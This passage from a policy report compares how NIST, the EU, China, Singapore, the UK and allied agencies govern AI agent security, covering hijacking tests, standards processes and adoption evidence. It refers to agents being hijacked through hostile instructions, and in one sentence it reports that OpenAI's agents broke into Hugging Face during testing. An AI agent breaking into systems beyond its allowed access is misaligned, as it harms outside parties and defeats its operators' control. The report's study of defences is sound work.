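Basing guidance on the practice of companies that run agents keeps it close to what works, because those companies see how agents fail. But if NIST mostly records what the leading companies do, and auditors use its text as their criteria, those companies can pass audits without changing anything. NIST can reduce this risk by including measures that its own tests support but few companies have adopted. Judge Learned Hand did roughly the same in The T.J. Hooper, when he held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios even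 though radios were not yet standard in the industry.

### Evidence of uptake and effect

Surveys show that voluntary guidance can spread widely. The research firm Gartner estimated that 30% of US organisations used the Cybersecurity Framework in 2015, a year after its release. Use can range from a full review to a mention in a presentation. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that the agencies responsible for critical infrastructure had not collected data on sector-wide improvements from the framework.

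There is much less data on agents. A Deloitte survey found that 74% of companies planned to deploy agents within two years but only 21% had a mature governance model for them, according to Help Net Security's *Deloitte strengthens AI governance to support trusted enterprise adoption* (2026). Deloitte sells help with such governance, and the companies judged their own maturity. The result also doesn't show how many of the 21% used NIST's guidance, or whether their agents were harder to hijack.

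Evidence that adoption reduces harm is harder still to find. The UK government reports that organisations with the controls in its Cyber Essentials scheme, a set of five basic measures, make 92% fewer insurance claims. The measures probably do help, but careful organisations are also more likely to join. That alone can produce a large difference. Suppose there are 100 careful firms, each with a 2% chance of a breach per year, and 100 careless firms with a 10% chance. Suppose also that a certificate changes nothing, and that 80 careful firms and 10 careless ones obtain it. The breach rates would be

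with the certificate: (80 × 2% + 10 × 10%) ÷ 90 ≈ 2.9%

without it: (20 × 2% + 90 × 10%) ÷ 110 ≈ 8.5%

The certified firms would have about two-thirds fewer breaches thanks to a certificate that did nothing.

Laboratory tests, such as Anthropic's tests of its browser extension, avoid this problem because they compare the same agent with and without a safeguard. They can show that the safeguard works, but not that publishing advice about it leads anyone to install it. The government could measure that by phasing in a rule for agents by contract date and comparing incidents at suppliers already under the rule with those at similar suppliers not yet covered.

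### Careless firms and paperwork

The usual complaint about voluntary guidance is that the least careful firms ignore it. Under California's optional audits, for example, a developer that expects to fail can choose not to request one. Supporters can reply that customers and insurers enforce the guidance. This is partly true for business software, because a vendor that wants to sell to hospitals can't ignore what they ask for.

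But market pressure works only when buyers ask for proof of security, and people who download a cheap shopping agent seldom request an audit report. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they were being tested, so there was no customer, and Hugging Face had no contract that let it demand anything. The complaint about voluntary guidance is therefore right about harm to outsiders, and some binding rules seem necessary. The case of the defence contractors shows that someone independent must also check compliance.

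The opposite worry is that binding rules adopted too early turn security into paperwork. This happened under the original 2002 version of FISMA. The State Department's security chief later told Congress that the department had spent $133 million over six years on about 95,000 pages of documents about its systems. The department then began scanning its computers continuously and grading each office on the results, and its own measure of risk fell by almost 90% in a year. That measure covered only Windows computers, and offices may have focused on whatever improved their grades. Even so, the comparison suggests that the problem was requiring documents instead of measurements.

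Agents would make paper compliance even less useful, because a vendor can replace the model the week after an audit. A binding rule could require new hijacking tests after each major change without specifying which filter to install. It could also require companies to keep logs and notify victims promptly. Desai warns that the market will have gaps if smaller developers can't afford assessments, so a light test for low-risk agents makes more sense than requiring the same expensive certificate for every agent.

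California may have to decide on such details before NIST publishes its overlay for agents. If the overlay isn't out by May 2027, when the criteria for verifiers are due, the state's first official verifiers of AI systems will probably work from private criteria such as AIUC-1.

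## How other governments and international bodies approach agent security

NIST can test agents and advise on them, but it can't require anyone to follow its advice. Other governments divide the work differently. Britain has one body for testing and another for security advice, while Singapore relies mainly on advice. The European Union gives legal weight to standards that private associations write, and China is drafting a standard that companies will have to follow.

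### From British advice to a European standard

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the science ministry, has no power to demand a model from a developer. Its test software, Inspect, has been free for anyone to use since May 2024. An Inspect test has three main parts: a dataset of tasks, a solver (the model with its scaffold and tools), and a scorer that grades the result. Testers can measure how much the scaffold matters by changing the solver while keeping the dataset and scorer the same. Inspect also logs each run, so two laboratories that get different hijacking rates can compare what their agents did.

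NIST staff released their extended AgentDojo in a version for Inspect, which makes it easier for the two institutes to run the same attacks. But if a shared scorer fails to detect a certain kind of leak, every laboratory that uses it will miss that leak, and their matching results will be falsely reassuring.

In November 2023, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that advises companies and public bodies, published guidelines for secure AI development with its American counterpart, CISA. The British government issued a voluntary code of practice on the cyber security of AI in January 2025. Three months later, the European standards organisation ETSI published a technical specification on the same subject, with 13 principles and 72 more detailed provisions covering five phases of an AI system's life (ETSI, 2025).

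The full European standard, EN 304 223, followed in December as ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). National standards organisations approved it by vote, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI*. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces it to both the guidelines and the code. The standard came 25 months after the first guidelines, which is quick for a formal standard, probably because the committee started with a text that others had already debated.

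The European standard EN 304 223 covers AI systems in general. The risks it addresses include indirect prompt injection, according to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI*. Under the British code it is based on, developers and operators are to give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems. A company could meet such requirements without knowing how often its agent can be hijacked.

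The standard is also voluntary. The Estonian standards catalogue lists no related directives or regulations for EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). Following EN 304 223 therefore does not automatically count as complying with EU law.

### How harmonised standards work

The EU's AI Act states many of its duties in general terms. For example, a high-risk AI system must withstand attempts by outsiders to change its behaviour by exploiting its weaknesses. Hijacking is such an attempt, but the act doesn't explain how to test for it. Harmonised standards are meant to supply this kind of detail, in five steps:

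1. The European Commission asks the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC for standards on particular duties. It did so for the AI Act in 2023.
2. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, writes drafts, and national standards bodies comment and vote.
3. CEN and CENELEC publish the finished standards.
4. The Commission checks whether each one accurately reflects the law.
5. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal of the European Union.

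A company that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities must assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence that it doesn't. A company may comply another way, but it must then show that its own method meets those requirements, so most companies will probably choose the standard.

The first standards were due in August 2025, but CEN and CENELEC moved the date to 2026 (Euronews, 2025). In a newsletter, Adam Leon Smith blames the delay on the complexity of the task, the organisations' limited resources, and the need for consensus in one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. Some of the act's requirements also had no counterpart in existing international work.

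In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC agreed on exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes one measure, a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed texts. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that the faster procedure could undermine consensus. The committee's membership had already drawn criticism, and a complaint to the European Ombudsman raised concerns about its mix of experts and the transparency of the process.

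Publishing a standard won't immediately create a presumption of conformity, because the European Commission starts its review only after publication, according to its *General FAQ*. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

Even then, these standards will cover only some agents. The AI Act classifies a system mainly by its use, so an agent that screens job applicants is high-risk. The expense agent described earlier probably isn't, even though a hijacker could do a lot of damage with it. Companies that make general-purpose models have separate duties, which the standards for high-risk systems don't cover.

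Unlike NIST, national authorities can fine a company that breaches the high-risk rules up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower figure.

### China's mandatory standard for agents

China's main technical committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, has issued guidelines for deploying and using agents. It opened a consultation on them on 31 March 2026, closed it on 15 April and issued the final text on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines* (2026). Two weeks is very little time for a hospital or a small company to study a technical draft. NIST gave commenters on its request two months.

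MLex's *China issues new guidelines on deployment, use of AI agents* (2026) reports that, under the guidelines, organisations should assess an agent's security before use, strengthen its defences before deployment, restrict its permissions throughout and erase its data securely when they retire it. USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline* describes the document as intended to support organisations, which is more accurate for a practice guideline than MLex's statement that it "requires" these steps.

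A second TC260 document, on how agents interact with each other and with tools, was still a draft when its consultation closed on 12 August, and no final version is known to have appeared. MLex's *China seeks views on AI agent interaction security standard* (2026) says the draft covers subjects including identity checks, access control, agent registration and tool calls, which are similar to those in NIST's identity project. China also has a national standard for connecting agents, reported in June in Cao's *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (2026). Its seven parts are recommendations, and the Russian technology site iXBT describes the standard as covering everything from an agent's registration and credentials to its use of outside services.

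The bigger change is a planned standard with legal force. The Standardization Administration of China's *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026), a notice dated 27 June, schedules 29 mandatory standards. Most concern products such as woodworking machines, but the first will set basic security requirements for agents. The notice allows 18 months, so the standard should be ready around the end of 2027.

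The standard will apply to agents offered to the public, according to People's Posts and Telecommunications News, an industry newspaper whose article Xinhua republished. The newspaper calls it the world's first mandatory national standard on agent security. It is meant to turn broad limits into requirements that laboratories can test, and to give regulators a legal basis for supervision and market access. The main drafters are China Mobile (a state-owned telecoms company), an electronics standards institute and the national computer emergency response centre.

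China had an urgent reason to act, because its vulnerability database recorded 111 flaws associated with OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, between 14 and 28 April, according to Xinhua's *China accelerates AI agent governance amid emerging security risks*. A binding standard could constrain vendors who ignore advice, but it could also make immature defences a legal requirement if it prescribes particular products. No public draft is known yet.

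### Advice from Singapore and the allied cyber agencies

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026, two weeks after NIST published its questions. The government's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), presents it as the first comprehensive guide of its kind. Baker McKenzie (2026) summarises the framework as advising organisations to assess and limit risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place and enable users to act responsibly. For the expense agent, that could mean a spending limit, a named manager who answers for the agent, logs it can't edit, and training for the employees who use it.

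Singapore's framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out. This applies whether they built or bought the agent.

Singapore's Cyber Security Agency has written more specific advice for the people who own and secure agent systems. The agency consulted on it from October to the end of December 2025 (*CSA Releases An Addendum To Support System Owners*, 2025) and released the final version on 17 June 2026. Its web page, *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), still describes the document as out for consultation, but Baker McKenzie confirms that it is final and that its measures are voluntary.

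The allied guidance of 1 May 2026, from six cyber agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, is also voluntary. It is 30 pages long and is the first guidance on agents from this group of countries, according to Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026). The NSA and CISA took part for the US, but NIST is not an author.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) includes the unusual advice that organisations consider other solutions for repetitive tasks, including dropping low-value processes, because these may be less risky than an agent. For instance, a company that stops requiring receipts for small purchases has fewer emails for an agent to read. In much of its work, NIST assumes that an organisation will use agents and needs help to do so safely. The allied agencies have no need to promote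 adoption, so they can more easily advise against it.

A company operating in all five countries also benefits from having one set of advice instead of five. But the agencies have not published any measurement of how much safer following it makes an organisation.

### Nine participants test agents together

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has tried to make governments' agent tests more alike. Its third joint exercise was the first about agents, and the network published the results in July 2025. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists participants from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK, but none from the US, a founding member of the network.

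One strand of the third joint testing exercise covered leaks of sensitive information and fraud, in English and other languages including French, Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. The other covered cybersecurity, where the danger is that an agent can attack other people's computers. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that three members ran the cybersecurity tests. The exercise was mainly about the difficulties of testing agents, so it provides lessons on method rather than a ranking of models.

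Agents had trouble handling sensitive data even when nobody attacked them. In a follow-up study of leaks during routine use, Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) recall that some agents misjudged how sensitive the data was or who would see it, while others made things up. A filter for hostile instructions wouldn't prevent these or other failures that involve no attacker.

The exercise also showed that automated and human graders can disagree because people have different opinions about a task and its context. Suppose an agent sends a client the notes of a meeting, including a remark that an employee is ill. An automated check for passwords and account numbers finds nothing wrong. One human grader calls the remark a leak, and another thinks the client needed to know why the work was late. Running the same software in both laboratories won't settle the disagreement unless the laboratories first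 write down who may see which information.

Laboratories should also be careful with the percentage of cases in which their graders agree. If two graders each mark 10% of runs as leaks, entirely at random, they will still agree in

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases

A common correction, Cohen's kappa, measures how far the agreement exceeds chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

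If these graders agreed in 90% of cases, κ would be only (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or about 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Testing agents in several languages is also difficult because a poor translation can make a task ambiguous. A worse score in Kiswahili may therefore be due to the translation rather than the agent. Native speakers need to check the tasks, the tool outputs and the grading. The network's guide to benchmarks, published a year later, leaves out agent tests, so governments still lack a common procedure for testing agents.

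### How an ISO/IEC standard comes about

A method doesn't become an international standard just because nine participants have tried it. International standards for AI usually come from ISO and IEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. Their joint committee on information technology has one subcommittee for AI, SC 42, and another for security, SC 27. The American member of ISO is the American National Standards Institute, a private non-profit, so NIST's staff take part as experts but don't cast the country's vote.

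A national body or committee proposes a project, and the members vote on whether to start it. Approval requires two-thirds of the voting members, and at least four or five countries must commit to providing experts. The experts write drafts, answer comments from national bodies and submit a near-final text to all members for a vote. The text passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against.

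Developing an international standard takes years. ISO (2026) lists a framework for security evaluation, proposed in April 2026, with a 36-month development track that would end in 2029. By comparison, the agent protocol MCP became incompatible with its earlier versions less than two years after its launch. Standards projects can also overrun. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) backed extending work on a taxonomy of AI methods by nine months, to April 2027, over the UK's objection. At the same meeting, the subcommittee clarified the scope of a standard on logging events in AI systems, which could eventually help people investigate agent incidents.

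ISO and IEC's 2022 vocabulary, as quoted by Yang (2024) in *AI智能体的安全挑战及应对建议*, defines an agent as any automated entity that reacts to its surroundings and acts in pursuit of its goals. This would probably include a robot vacuum cleaner, whereas NIST's definition requires a generative AI model. A laboratory and a customer could therefore both use "agent" correctly and mean different products.

No ISO/IEC standard devoted to agent security is known to be in force. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) has a project on security requirements for agents, and in July 2026 it wrote to both subcommittees about its wider programme, according to its *LS on the SG17 Agentic AI security and trust standardization programme* (2026). Such contact can prevent duplication, but it doesn't oblige ITU or either subcommittee to wait for the others.

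A country that brings a finished method to such a committee has an advantage, as EN 304 223 shows. China Mobile is trying this at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet protocols. The draft *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes four main dimensions and 55 metrics for testing agents. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and this one has no official standing and expires in January 2027. But China Mobile is also the first-named drafter of China's mandatory standard. If both documents used the same metrics, Chinese companies would already know how to pass the international test.

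NIST can also offer evidence, such as its experiment with repeated attacks, which could help a committee decide how many attempts an attacker should get. Other countries could repeat the experiment and object if they got different results. International standards also extend a national body's reach. World Trade Organization rules generally require governments to base technical regulations on relevant international standards, so a method in an ISO/IEC standard could become law in countries that have never dealt with NIST. Because attacks stop working in much less than 36 months, such a standard should specify how to run and report a hijacking test and let laboratories choose the attacks.

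### Powers and documents compared

The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Body | What it may do | Main document for agents | Status | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST and its AI centre (US) | Test by agreement, advise, contribute to standards | *Key Practices* on agent incidents | Version 1.0, October 2026 | Voluntary |
| UK AI Security Institute | Test by agreement, publish test software | None; Inspect supports agent tests | In use since May 2024 | None |
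| NCSC (UK) and five allied cyber agencies | Advise | *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* | Final, May 2026 | Voluntary |
| ETSI | Set standards | EN 304 223, on AI systems in general | Final, December 2025 | Voluntary, with no link to EU law |
| Infocomm Media Development Authority (Singapore) | Advise on agents | Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI | Launched January 2026 | Voluntary |
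| Cyber Security Agency of Singapore | Advise on agents | Addendum on securing agentic AI | Final, June 2026 | Voluntary |
| CEN and CENELEC | Set standards at the Commission's request | AI Act standards for high-risk systems | Late; due by the end of 2026 | Presumption of conformity after the Commission's review |
| European Commission and national authorities | Test and enforce | AI Act, where an agent falls under it | In force, with high-risk duties from December 2027 | Binding, with fines |
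| TC260 (China) | Write guidelines and draft national standards | Guidelines on deploying and using agents | Final, July 2026 | Voluntary |
| TC260, under China's internet regulator | Draft a mandatory standard | Basic security requirements for agents | Planned for about the end of 2027 | Binding once in force |
| International network of AI institutes | Test jointly, compare methods | Joint agent-testing exercise | Published July 2025 | None |
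| ISO and IEC | Set standards | None on agent security; a definition from 2022 | No known agent security standard in force | Voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it |
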